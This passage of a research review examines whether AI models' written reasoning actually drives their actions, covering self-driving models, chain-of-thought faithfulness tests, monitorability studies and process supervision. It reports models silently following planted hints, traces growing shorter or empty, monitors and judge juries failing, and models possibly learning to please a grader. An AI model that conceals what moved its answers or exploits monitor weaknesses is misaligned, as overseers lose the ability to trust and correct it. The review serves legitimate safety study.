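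They then replaced the text. To check the method, they passed each model's own text through the same procedure. Alpamayo's trajectories did not change, and ORION's changed by less than two millimetres.

On an empty road, the driving model ORION sped up from an average of 6.45 to 8.17 metres per second when given a text about a pedestrian blocking the lane, which should have made it slow down. Another text, which ORION had written and which recommended keeping speed, shortened its predicted path over three seconds by 0.44 metres. Shuffling the words into nonsense shortened the path by almost the same amount, 0.43 metres, and replacing every word with "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres. ORION's trajectory thus depends on its text, but not on what the words mean. The researchers infer that its text and its driving match because both respond to the same images.

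The path Alpamayo-1.5 planned changed with the meaning of the sentence inserted into its reasoning. On the same empty road, a false sentence about stopping for a stationary car shortened the path planned for the next two seconds by 0.39 metres. A sentence about a pedestrian shortened it by 0.35 metres, and one about accelerating on a clear road lengthened it by 0.08 metres. When the researchers inserted the sentence about the stationary car at every step, the car was 20.1 metres behind its usual position after 5.9 seconds.

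On a suburban route, Alpamayo-1.5 kept writing about speed bumps and animals that were not there, and it got stuck in all four attempts. When those claims were replaced with a sentence saying the road was clear, it finished the route every time. Comparing the original claims with the simulator's true state would have shown that they were false.

The same influence is dangerous when the inserted claim is false. In another test, the researchers put a real obstacle on the road and told the model at every step that the road was clear and it should accelerate. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the centre in three of four. The model always stopped for a stopped car, which filled more of the view. Without the inserted sentence, it stopped for all of these obstacles every time. A model that acts on its claims therefore needs someone or something to check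 them. ORION avoids this danger only because what it writes doesn't affect how it drives.

The sentences that Alpamayo-1.5 received here contained an order as well as a fact, as did the substituted text about the yellow arrow. Someone would have to insert "there is a stationary car in the lane" without the word "stop" to learn whether the model acts on the fact or only follows the order.

### Why three studies disagree

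The third study, *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the reasons have almost no effect on the driving. It tested ten driving models and three general-purpose models with 7,285 questions about what causes a car to behave as it does, such as whether the car would still have driven on if the light had been red. Across the models, the share of correct answers had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the trajectories ($r = -0.1$).

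The researchers also described a changed scene in the prompt and compared the new trajectory with the original. ORION's trajectory was essentially unchanged in 98.7% of cases, and Alpamayo-1.5's in 34%. Neither result settles whether a model acts on the reasons it writes. Models that answer questions well may drive poorly for many reasons, and a model can reasonably ignore a prompt that describes a red light when its cameras still show a green one.

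A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing whether models act on their stated reasons. In one scene, where a car was accelerating through a green light, the researchers replaced each model's reasoning with five alternatives: a pedestrian approaching, a red light with an emergency stop, fast acceleration, a left turn, and a right turn. OpenREAD, another driving model, planned visibly different trajectories only when the researchers hid the images. Alpamayo-1.5's five trajectories stayed close together even when the researchers hid both the images and the record of the car's recent motion.

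All three groups tested Alpamayo-1.5, so differences between models can't explain their disagreement. The test scenes explain part of it. Alpamayo learned from recordings of real roads, so CARLA's artificial images probably weaken its vision and give the text more influence. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the size of their effects as an upper limit. Their scenes for measuring braking were also empty, so nothing in the images competed strongly with the inserted text. In Manalu and colleagues' recorded drives, a sentence might contradict a clearly visible truck.

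But the measured effects are not as far apart as the verdicts. False sentences about obstacles shortened Alpamayo-1.5's two-second path by 0.35 to 0.39 metres in CARLA. Changing the content of its reasons moved its whole trajectory by an average of 0.48 to 0.64 metres on the recorded drives. The two measures differ, but neither effect is large. Gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared would shorten the two-second path by 4 metres, so a sentence telling the car to stop shortened each plan by only about a tenth as much. The effect grew to 20 metres because the researchers repeated the sentence at every step. Both verdicts can be true of the same model because Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the effect went in the right direction and was clearly different from zero, while Manalu and colleagues tested whether it was large compared with the effect of losing the cameras.

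The null result from Chembu and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the others. The inserted text did not change Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory even when the model had no images, so the result can't be explained just by a visible green light outweighing a sentence about a red one. Still, this experiment deserves the least weight of the three. It covers one scene, and the researchers judged the trajectories by eye. They also don't describe a condition in which inserted text did change the trajectory, so the text may never have reached the model's action expert.

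The two studies that edited ORION's text both suggest that its meaning has little effect on how the model drives. Manalu and colleagues found that inserting a decision to go the opposite way had no more effect than a paraphrase, and Nguyen and colleagues found that the model braked the same whether the text made sense or not.

A driving model's actions can agree with its stated reasons without depending on them, so agreement and dependence need separate tests. The actions of ORION and AutoVLA largely agree with their reasons but depend little on what the reasons mean. Alpamayo-1.5's actions depend on that meaning to some degree, but often disagree with the reasons. An investigator can measure agreement from a car's logs alone, but measuring dependence requires rerunning the model with altered text. Neither agreement nor dependence guarantees that the text is true. Despite its high agreement,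 ORION mentioned nonexistent objects in up to 72% of its texts when a pedestrian was in its lane.

### Rewarding reasons that match the action

Developers can try to train models to act more consistently on the reasons they write. *Alpamayo-R1* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used a consistency reward, based on how well the trajectory matches the model's own reasoning. According to Chembu and colleagues, this supplemented rewards for the quality of the reasoning and of the trajectory, because rewarding the reasoning alone had made the trajectories worse.

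Training a model with a reward for consistency between its text and its trajectory can make the trajectory follow the text, or it can make the text describe the trajectory the network would have chosen anyway. Comparing the public models gives a rough test of which happened, because Alpamayo-1.5 went through a reinforcement learning stage that the released version of Alpamayo-R1 did not.

Alpamayo-1.5 clearly depends more on the text than its predecessor, Alpamayo-R1. In CARLA, the false sentences about a pedestrian and a stationary car shortened Alpamayo-R1's path by 0.04 and 0.07 metres, a sixth or less of the effect on Alpamayo-1.5. On the recorded drives, negating the decision had 3% of the camera effect on Alpamayo-R1 and 18% on Alpamayo-1.5. But the match between stated and actual direction did not improve (49% for Alpamayo-R1, 46% for Alpamayo-1.5).

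It is unclear how much of this is due to the reward. Manalu and colleagues describe the two models as differing only in the last stage of training, but Nguyen and colleagues report that Alpamayo-1.5 also has a stronger language and vision model and was trained on more data.

The consistency reward may also weaken a model's reasoning. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9% of the questions in CausalDriveBench correctly, against 70.6% for the general-purpose model it descends from. OpenREAD, whose training rewards correct answers separately from good driving, lost only 2.3 percentage points. Chembu and colleagues suspect that the consistency reward penalizes correct reasoning about unusual situations when it doesn't fit a typical trajectory. They did not retrain a model to test this, and the comparison rests on three models that differ in many other ways.

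### A critic for every link

A driving model's stated reason can match its action and still be wrong about the scene. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) had a person compare 200 Alpamayo outputs from before and after reinforcement learning. The trajectories often improved in cases where the reasoning had stayed the same or become worse. The researchers therefore trained a critic, Pinocchio, to check the whole chain from image to action.

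Their driving model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a short decision such as "yield", and then plans a trajectory. The critic checks five links:

- the image and the description
- the description and the justification
- the justification and the decision
- the decision and the trajectory
- the justification and the trajectory

For each link, the critic estimates the probability that the two parts are consistent. The driving model then learns from a reward that combines the accuracy of its trajectory with the logarithms of these five probabilities, plus a reward for using the right format. Because of the logarithms, a probability near zero for one link sharply lowers the reward, however high the other four are.

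The critic learned from labels by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which matched the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link. The results below are for roughly 20,000 German driving scenes, after training on American ones.

| What the training rewarded | Trajectory error | All five links consistent | Justification fits trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 43.2% |
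| Accurate trajectory | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 59.1% |
| Reasons tested by swapping in others | 4.20 m | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Reasons that resemble an expert's | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 64.8% |
| Accurate trajectory and Pinocchio's approval | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 71.1% |

Pinocchio gave the most consistent reasoning, with a trajectory error about 4% above the lowest. But Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and graded the final test, so the model may partly have learned to write reasoning that Gemini scores highly, much as the frozen-lake agents did with their judge. Imitating an expert's reasons worked better on the links that involve the scene description, where the critic was least accurate.

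The researchers also painted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their model recognised the hazard and responded to it for the stated reason in five scenes (7.6%), compared with three (4.6%) for Alpamayo-1.5. The paper describes this two-scene difference as a 1.6-fold improvement.

Foutter and colleagues prove that a model whose action passes through its reasoning must be consistent. They stress that the converse fails, since a consistent model can still compute its action by another route. The proof also depends on each step following the *meaning* of the one before, and ORION's response to repetitions of "depicts" shows that text can influence a trajectory without any sensible relation between them. A consistency score can therefore help find bad explanations, but an engineer still has to edit the trained model's reasons to learn whether it acts on them.

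### Reasons of two to six tokens

In *XCoT-VLA* (2026), from the carmaker XPeng, the model writes its reason as two to six tokens from a fixed vocabulary instead of a sentence. For a right turn near a pedestrian, it might write RIGHT_TURN_PREPARE, DECELERATE and HAZARD_YIELD. The part that plans the trajectory then uses these tokens and the images.

To make the training labels, XPeng's software extracts the manoeuvre from a recorded drive, and several vision-language models propose reasons for it. The software keeps the reason they agree on most and translates the result into tokens. During training, the planner receives these correct tokens. They partly describe the trajectory it has to predict, so training strongly encourages the planner to use them.

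The tokens improved the planned trajectories. On ordinary drives, the average error along the road was 1.65 metres without reasons, 1.44 with reasons written as ordinary sentences, and 1.32 with the tokens. On lane changes, the sideways error after six seconds fell from 1.62 metres to 0.77 with ordinary sentences and 0.65 with the tokens, so most of that gain came from having a written reason of any kind.

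Short reasons improve speed more than accuracy. XPeng's planner has to update 12 times a second, which leaves 83 milliseconds for each plan. The team estimates that six tokens take at most 66 milliseconds on a powerful data-centre chip, while 80 tokens of prose take at least 279 milliseconds.

The labels give a checker less to test. RED_LIGHT_HOLD implies that the light is red, which a camera frame can confirm or refute. But DECELERATE is an order that makes no claim about the world, and HAZARD_YIELD does not identify the hazard. The labels also come from models that were shown what the driver did and asked to explain it, so the reasons may be plausible but not the driver's.

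XPeng calls these reasons "executable", but the paper reports no experiment that changed the tokens and measured the effect on the trajectory. Such a test would be unusually easy because each decision has only one standard wording, so researchers wouldn't need a paraphrase as a control. They could replace DECELERATE with KEEP_SPEED, leave the images unchanged, and measure how many metres farther the car would travel before stopping.

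## Do language models' stated reasons show what moved them?

Researchers ran similar tests on ordinary language models in 2023, before the driving experiments. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues added a cue to the question that favoured one answer and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned it. Models acted on such cues without mentioning them, as Wang (2026) recounts in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues cut the model's written reasoning short, added mistakes to it or reworded it, then checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer without the second half of its reasoning, it did not need that half to reach the answer.

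Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, match each test to the problem it can catch:

| Change | What to look for | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Plant a hint in the question | Whether the trace mentions the hint when the answer changes | The model made up its reasons afterwards |
| Cut or corrupt the trace | Whether the answer gets worse | The content of the text is not what produces the answer |
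| Reword the trace, keeping its meaning | Whether the answer gets worse | The exact wording carries information that readers cannot see |

### Hints that the model leaves out

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) give a typical example in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They asked a 14-billion-parameter model what Pope Urban II was talking about when he discussed Jerusalem, and it correctly chose pilgrimage. When the question also mentioned that a "Stanford professor" favoured the answer about trade routes, the model switched to trade routes. Across 398 questions, it chose the expert's wrong answer 112 times. It had answered 48 of those 112 questions correctly without the hint. The hint's influence is less certain in the other 64 cases, because the model was also wrong without it.

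In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues planted hints in prompts for reasoning models, which learn to write long reasoning traces before they answer. These traces could look plausible while leaving out what had driven the answer.

A model can pass the usual hint test by mentioning the hint once and then following it, without ever writing that it has decided to. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...*, therefore looked for the decision itself. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model learns that its user is liberal or conservative. The user's message may contain this information, or a tool may return it. It may be a plain summary, or the model may have to infer it from emails or browsing history. If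 $F$ is the share of answers that follow the user's preference, and $D$ is the share of those whose trace records a decision to do so, the share of silent adoption is

$$U = F\,(1 - D)$$

With $F = 0.5$ and $D = 0.6$, a fifth of all answers follow the preference without a record of the decision.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the preference came from a tool than when the same text was in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

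Some answers will have matched the preference by coincidence, leaving no decision to record. Gema and colleagues reduce this problem by counting only cases in which the same model took no firm position without the cue. The two judges that read the traces disagreed about absolute rates but found the same gaps. The cues were preferences, not facts about a scene, but an agent gets most of its facts through tools and sensors too. If the pattern also holds for facts, the agent's traces will be least complete about the information from those sources.

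OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in tests of this kind, monitors that read only Astra's traces generally learned less about its behaviour than they did from those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the decline came from shorter traces, some of them empty. On health questions where the planted change was a patient's opinion, the gap remained even in longer traces. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the trace gave what looked like an independent rationale. Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than Sol's did, so an evaluator who read only the traces would have missed some of the disclosure.

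### When the choice settles

Okcu and colleagues ran a finer version of the truncation test on their maze-walking agent. They stopped its reasoning at 98,310 points across 1,276 decisions and made it choose a move each time. The probability the agent gave its eventual move averaged 0.35 at first and rose to 0.92 by the last quarter of the trace. In the median decision, the preferred move stopped changing 49% of the way through. It had almost always settled before the agent announced its choice in the text, typically 523 tokens earlier.

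About half of a typical trace was unnecessary for the choice. Later claims could still matter, because adding one contrary sentence could overturn most of the agent's choices, even confident ones. A false claim late in the trace could therefore change the action even where a true one might have changed nothing.

### True claims that the model doesn't act on

A model's stated reasons are incomplete if they omit a hint it used. A model can also correctly state what matters and then fail to act on it, which researchers call the knowing-doing gap. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap.

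Their task was a game with several coloured buttons, each giving a random reward around a hidden average. A standard method, upper confidence bound, scores each button by adding its average reward so far to a bonus that shrinks as the player presses it more. The player then presses the button with the highest score. The researchers had Gemma 2, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, write out the method, calculate the scores and choose a button, for 50 turns in each of 64 games.

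The model's calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time and pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time. For example, it might calculate that an untried blue button had the highest score, then press red because red had given high rewards. When the researchers made the model try every button at the start, it performed nearly as well as the standard method, so its main weakness was that it explored too little.

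*PaperGuide* (2026) repeated the test with three buttons and a 7-billion-parameter model. The model reasoned correctly in only 13.7% of steps and acted on its reasoning in 41.6% of those, so it failed more often at the calculation than at acting on a correct one.

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tested four much stronger models. Each managed the stock of an electronics importer for 26 simulated weeks, while hidden problems such as port congestion came and went. Each model had to write a rationale for every order, and another model checked whether the rationale named a problem that existed. The skill score is 0 for a simple ordering rule that ignores all warning signs and 1 for a reference program that updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule. The program gets the same data as the model but is also given the true odds of each problem.

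| Model | Problems named | Skill | Stock ran out, problem named | Stock ran out, problem missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% | 19% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% | 11% |

All four models were good at naming problems, but two of them spent more than the rule that used none of the warning signs. When congestion lasted for weeks, stock ran out in 34% to 43% of the weeks in which a model had correctly named a problem. These percentages overstate how often the models failed to act, because weeks bad enough to notice are also bad enough to make stock run out, and stock may also run out because of an order placed weeks earlier.

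Part of the gap may come from false assumptions or predictions that nobody graded, rather than from a failure to act on knowledge. In week 22 of one run, Claude Sonnet 5 had been out of stock for two weeks and correctly wrote in its rationale that the port was congested. It ordered nothing because it already had 104 units in transit. Those units were stuck behind the congestion, but the model wrongly assumed they would cover demand. The grader checked only whether the rationale named the problem, so it missed the false assumption.

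Wang tested more directly, in simulated poker, whether agents act on the decisions they state. The agent estimated its chance of winning and the share of the pot it had to pay, restated a rule for choosing a move, wrote its decision on a labelled line, and then acted. Its action contradicted the labelled decision in only 0.7% to 1.8% of cases, depending on the model. Careless measurement can create most of an apparent gap between decision and action. A program that guessed the decision from free text reported contradictions in 22% to 26% of cases, mostly because the models mention several options before choosing one.

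Claude Haiku 4.5 mainly erred by failing to apply a rule it had just restated. In one poker hand, it put its chance of winning at 42% and the required share at 16.7%. Under the rule, it should have raised because the difference exceeded 5 points, but it only called, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Of 218 such errors, 99.5% were too cautious. Instructing the model to apply the rule mechanically halved the error rate, from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. Schmied and colleagues' results fit this account, since their model also calculated correctly but didn't act on the result.

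A labelled decision predicts an agent's next action well, but "call" is not a claim about the world. The weakest connection was between the claims and the decision. A program can check that connection in poker because the rule is explicit and 42 is more than 21.7, but few driving decisions have such a rule.

In other cases a model may lack the means to do what it intends. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models that chose laboratory experiments wrote that they meant to explore, but the strength of that intention did not correlate with the novelty of their choices. The correlation became positive once the models had a tool that estimated uncertainty. The paper calls this an "intention-ability gap". Stronger models may also have a smaller gap even without such a tool. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that the gap between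 belief and action largely closed for GPT-5.4 mini in games with two possible actions, but reopened in games with three.

### Visible, faithful and useful to a monitor

Li and colleagues argue that people often treat evidence about one property of a trace as evidence about another. A trace is *visible* if an observer can read it. It is *faithful* if its content reflects the computation behind the output. A behaviour is *monitorable* if a particular monitor, given the trace or the answer, detects it more accurately than a simple baseline. They also call a behaviour *localizable* if researchers can control it by changing one compact part of the network.

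In their first case study, models looked for security flaws in code. The researchers removed a direction in the 14-billion-parameter model's activations that was associated with identifying a flaw. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random directions. The result is thin evidence that the stated reasoning had some connection with the computation.

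A jury of three OpenAI models then judged whether each analysis was correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jurors were given the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer. Of 34 incorrect analyses by three models, they labelled only 4 as incorrect. On the 14-billion-parameter model's analyses, they matched the human label exactly 42% of the time, less than the 53% they would have scored by always choosing "correct". All three jurors accepted one explanation that a hidden null character made a program reserve too little memory. The explanation was coherent but wrong, because the functions that measured and copied the text all stopped at that character. A stricter rubric made the jurors reject almost everything. Two people given the same material agreed moderately well, so the task was possible, though hard.

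The second study used the questions with the expert's hint. A monitor correctly identified whether the hint had changed the answer in all 22 test cases. But a rule based only on the final answer did equally well, because every changed answer was the hinted one, so the monitor's perfect score is not evidence that the trace helped. Seven attempts to find a compact mechanism for the hint's influence failed.

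These studies support the researchers' narrow conclusion that a monitor can fail for reasons unrelated to faithfulness and can succeed without using the trace. They do not include a case where a good monitor fails on a trace known to be fully faithful. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a better jury might reverse the first result.

### When an imperfect trace is enough

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that a monitor does not need a complete account of a model's computation. If the monitor is checking whether an agent plans to delete a customer's files, the agent's written reasoning has to reveal that plan but can omit everything else. The paper distinguishes reasoning that a model writes to rationalise an answer from reasoning that it uses to compute one. If a model cannot multiply two long numbers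 without writing down the steps, a monitor can read those steps.

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025) tests how useful reasoning traces are to a monitor, and OpenAI applied the paper's test suite to Astra. The monitor answers questions about what the model did, such as whether a hint influenced it, which steps it took on a problem with few possible solutions, or whether it cheated on a coding task. Monitors that could read the traces did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and answers, and they generally did better still with longer traces. Traces can therefore be valuable for oversight even though models sometimes leave hints out of them. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning that a task required it to write out.

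This protection lasts only while the model needs to write out its reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated the length of competition maths problem, measured in human working time, that a model can solve half the time without writing a reasoning trace. The estimate was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra, though the institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. The argument from necessity is sound, but it now covers fewer tasks. It was never much help with tasks like braking for a pedestrian, which a network can do without writing anything. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the trace.

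### Training for monitorability, and disclosing it

Training pressure on traces can make them less informative. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) show in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that training can also push the other way. For each prompt $x$, they sample several traces $z$, each with its own output $o$. They reward a trace if it makes its own output more likely than the other traces do:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log p(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} p(o_i \mid x, z_k)\right]$$

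Here $n$ is the number of traces and $|o_i|$ is the length of the output. If an output has a probability of 0.8 given its own trace and 0.2 on average across all traces, the term in brackets is $\log 4$, or about 1.4. If the output is equally likely under every trace, the reward is zero. The method concentrates on the least informative traces. It also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow from a given trace, to keep it from inventing a private code.

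The researchers first trained an open model with 120 billion parameters to write shorter traces. On difficult science questions, its average score for coverage and legibility fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the savings in length. On competition maths, it recovered only 24% of the loss. The absolute changes are small, with a gain of less than 0.2 points on the science questions.

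A larger limitation for world-model claims is that the reward measures how much a trace reveals about the output, not about the world. A self-driving car that wrote only "I will brake" before braking could earn a high reward without stating that there was a pedestrian. The formula also does not favour a true reason over a false one that predicts the same action.

Outsiders depend on developers to learn whether traces are getting better or worse. Davies and Bearman audited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose about five matters: outside access to raw traces and architectural details, legibility, faithfulness, the share of harmful behaviour that monitors catch, and how much reading the trace adds to watching actions alone. All three companies reported the last fully and the other four partly. None published a full set of faithfulness tests. The companies also define their measures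 differently, so nobody can rank their models from the published figures.

Developers have at least disclosed the decline in how well their models can be monitored. Google DeepMind described monitoring Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging" than monitoring its past models, and Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful ones. OpenAI reported a decline for Astra but still released it. Outsiders may also receive only summaries of a model's reasoning. In the UK institute's long cybersecurity tests, up to 80% of Astra's summaries were missing.

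### What ground data leave untested

Claims about the world are easier to check than claims about a model's own motives, because a checker can test their accuracy without knowing anything about the network. But accuracy doesn't establish faithfulness. If a driving model reports a pedestrian and brakes, a camera frame can confirm that the pedestrian was there but can't show why the car braked. Testing that still requires editing the claim to see whether the action changes. Having a separate model choose the action from the claims alone would force the action to depend on them, rather than test whether it does.

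Coverage needs two further checks. The first is a hint test, which can find influences that the car does not report. For example, an engineer could add a message from a passenger who is late for a flight, which does not change whether any claim about the road is true. If the car then brakes later but makes the same claims, something outside the claims has affected it. This test cannot find a fact that the car wrongly ignored, such as the yellow arrow, because changing that fact may not change the trajectory. The second check is for these missing facts, and someone who knows what a careful driver would look for has to compare the list of claims with the scene.

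## What do factored cognition and process supervision contribute?

The research organisation Ought uses the term "factored cognition" for breaking sophisticated thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks, which workers can do without knowing the overall problem (*Factored Cognition*). For example, someone who knows what a careful driver looks for can turn that knowledge into a list of questions and give each one to a different person or program.

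Ought begins with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a hard question, but you can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself who work so fast that their answers arrive at once. Each copy can hand tasks to 100 more, and so on. Ought wanted to know which problems such a tree of workers could and couldn't solve. It also wanted to divide the work finely so that a model could learn from records of people taking small, explicit steps, and developers could then apply the trained model repeatedly to larger problems. This approach is central to Iterated Distillation and Amplification, Paul Christiano's proposal for aligning AI systems with what people want.

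The decision at the crosswalk divides like this:

| Sub-question | What it takes to answer |
|---|---|
| Is anyone in the crosswalk? | The camera image |
| How far ahead is she? | The camera image, or a laser sensor |
| Does the car's route cross this crosswalk? | A map and the planned route |
| Which traffic light applies to this lane? | A map |
| Will she still be in the lane in 1.3 seconds, when the car would reach her at its present speed? | A forecast |
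| How far will the car travel if it brakes now? | Its speed, and an assumption about the tyres' grip |
| Should it brake now? | Only the answers above |

The program that answers the last question never receives the image, so it can act only on the stated answers, as in a strict concept bottleneck. The program that looks for pedestrians never receives the passenger's message about being late for a flight, so the message can't affect its answer. But whoever writes the questions can still forget to ask about something relevant, such as the turn arrow.

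In process supervision, people understand the steps a system takes and give feedback on them directly. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022), an essay for Ought, contrasts such systems with those that learn only from final results. It gives the example of the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and the plan for unfolding it, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. Process supervision needs factored cognition, since a supervisor can judge a step separately only if it makes sense by itself.

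The essay gives two reasons to supervise steps. First, for some important questions, such as the effects of a policy over decades, outcomes arrive too late to learn from. Second, a capable system that learns from outcomes may game the measurement, for example by interfering with sensors. Stuhlmüller and Byun also discuss MuZero, a program that plays chess and Go. One of its parts predicts the next state from the current state and a move, as a world model would, but all the parts are trained together to win, so that part's numbers need not describe the board in a way anyone could check.

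### Feedback on steps in mathematics

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on school word problems. The outcome-based model started from five worked examples, wrote its own solutions and learned from those that reached the right answer. The process-based model learned to imitate solutions that people had written step by step. At test time each model wrote 96 solutions per problem. The researchers chose among these by taking the most common answer or by using a reward model, a second model that scores solutions. People then looked for mistakes in solutions that had reached the right answer.

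| Model learned from | How researchers chose a solution | Wrong answer | Right answer with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Written steps | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Written steps | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Written steps | Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

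Feedback on steps barely changed how often the answer was right, but it reduced mistakes in the reasoning behind right answers. In one solution, an outcome-trained model correctly calculated that a man uses six face masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and doubled six to get the right total for two days. The last column is noisy. For example, the 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if both raters had to see a mistake and 31.7% if only one did.

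The reward model trained only on final answers agreed with people's judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) used harder problems and much more feedback. People gave 800,000 labels to steps in 75,000 solutions, stopping at the first mistake in each. A process reward model trained on these labels estimated the probability that each step was correct, and a solution's score was the product of these probabilities. Choosing the highest-scoring solution solved 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, this method solved 72.9%, compared with 63.8%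 when choosing with a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% when choosing the most common answer.

These two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models and identical solutions. Feedback on steps produced the better reward model at every amount of data. The trend suggested that a small amount of feedback on steps works about as well as a large amount of feedback on outcomes, which fits the similar final-answer error rates Uesato and colleagues found with the two kinds of feedback. However, the 2023 experiments used reward models only to choose among finished solutions. They did not test what happens when a model trains against a reward model and can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

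### Answering sub-questions in isolation

Correct reasoning steps are little use as an explanation if the answer doesn't depend on them. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether factored cognition makes answers depend more on the stated steps, using a 2023 version of Anthropic's Claude and 1,200 multiple-choice questions. For example, to decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model wrote two sub-questions asking when each band formed. It answered each in a fresh context that did not contain the original question, then compared the two years, 1996 and 2004. In an intermediate method, the model wrote the same kind of sub-questions and answers in one continuous text.

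| Method | Correct answers | Answer changed after a planted mistake | Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No written reasoning | 79.7% | – | 16.6 points |
| Ordinary reasoning trace | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Sub-questions in one text | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Sub-questions in isolation | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Isolation made the answer depend more on the stated reasoning and less on the user's hint. It also lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, two thirds of the gain from an ordinary trace. Writing in sub-questions is not enough by itself, since the user's hint influenced the intermediate method more than any other. Even with isolation, the step that combines the answers receives the original question, including the hint, which probably explains the remaining loss of 9.2 points. A different bias, in which the right answer to every worked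 example was "A", had a similarly small effect on all three kinds of reasoning.

When the final answer depends more on the sub-answers, a wrong sub-answer does more damage. The size of the trade-off may also differ in current models, which are far more capable than the one in this experiment.

### From mathematics to agents

Some developers tried step-by-step feedback after 2023 but did not adopt it. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried process reward models and dropped them before training the reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project, DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. It also concluded that a model would inevitably learn to exploit a learned process reward. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*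 (2025) tested several ways of dividing the text and scoring the parts, with three sizes of model on two data sets, and found that none helped.

Theory has also weakened the case that feedback on steps is necessary. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that if the training data cover the relevant situations, learning from outcomes needs more data than learning from steps by at most a factor that is polynomial in the number of steps. That factor can still be large in practice. If it were the square of the number of steps, a 50-step task could need 2,500 times as much data.

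Labels for individual steps are also hard to obtain. To avoid paying people to write them, developers often restart a task from each step many times and count how often it succeeds. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) calls this unreliable for agents and infeasible in long, complex tasks. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, add that these counts can become a poor measure of whether the step is correct. They trained a checker to write a verdict on every step and then predict whether the final answer was right, and rewarded only that prediction. With 3,200 labelled solutions, a four-billion-parameter model learned to judge steps well, much as the earlier reward model had learned to recognise bad steps from final answers.

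*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether the mathematics results carry over. Its agents analyse data by writing code, running it and reading the results. An agent attempted each task 16 times, and a checker picked one of the attempts.

| How researchers chose an attempt | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Most common answer | 38.0% |
| Process reward model trained on mathematics, 72 billion parameters | 29.1% |
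| Their checker, 4 billion parameters, reading text only | 38.9% |
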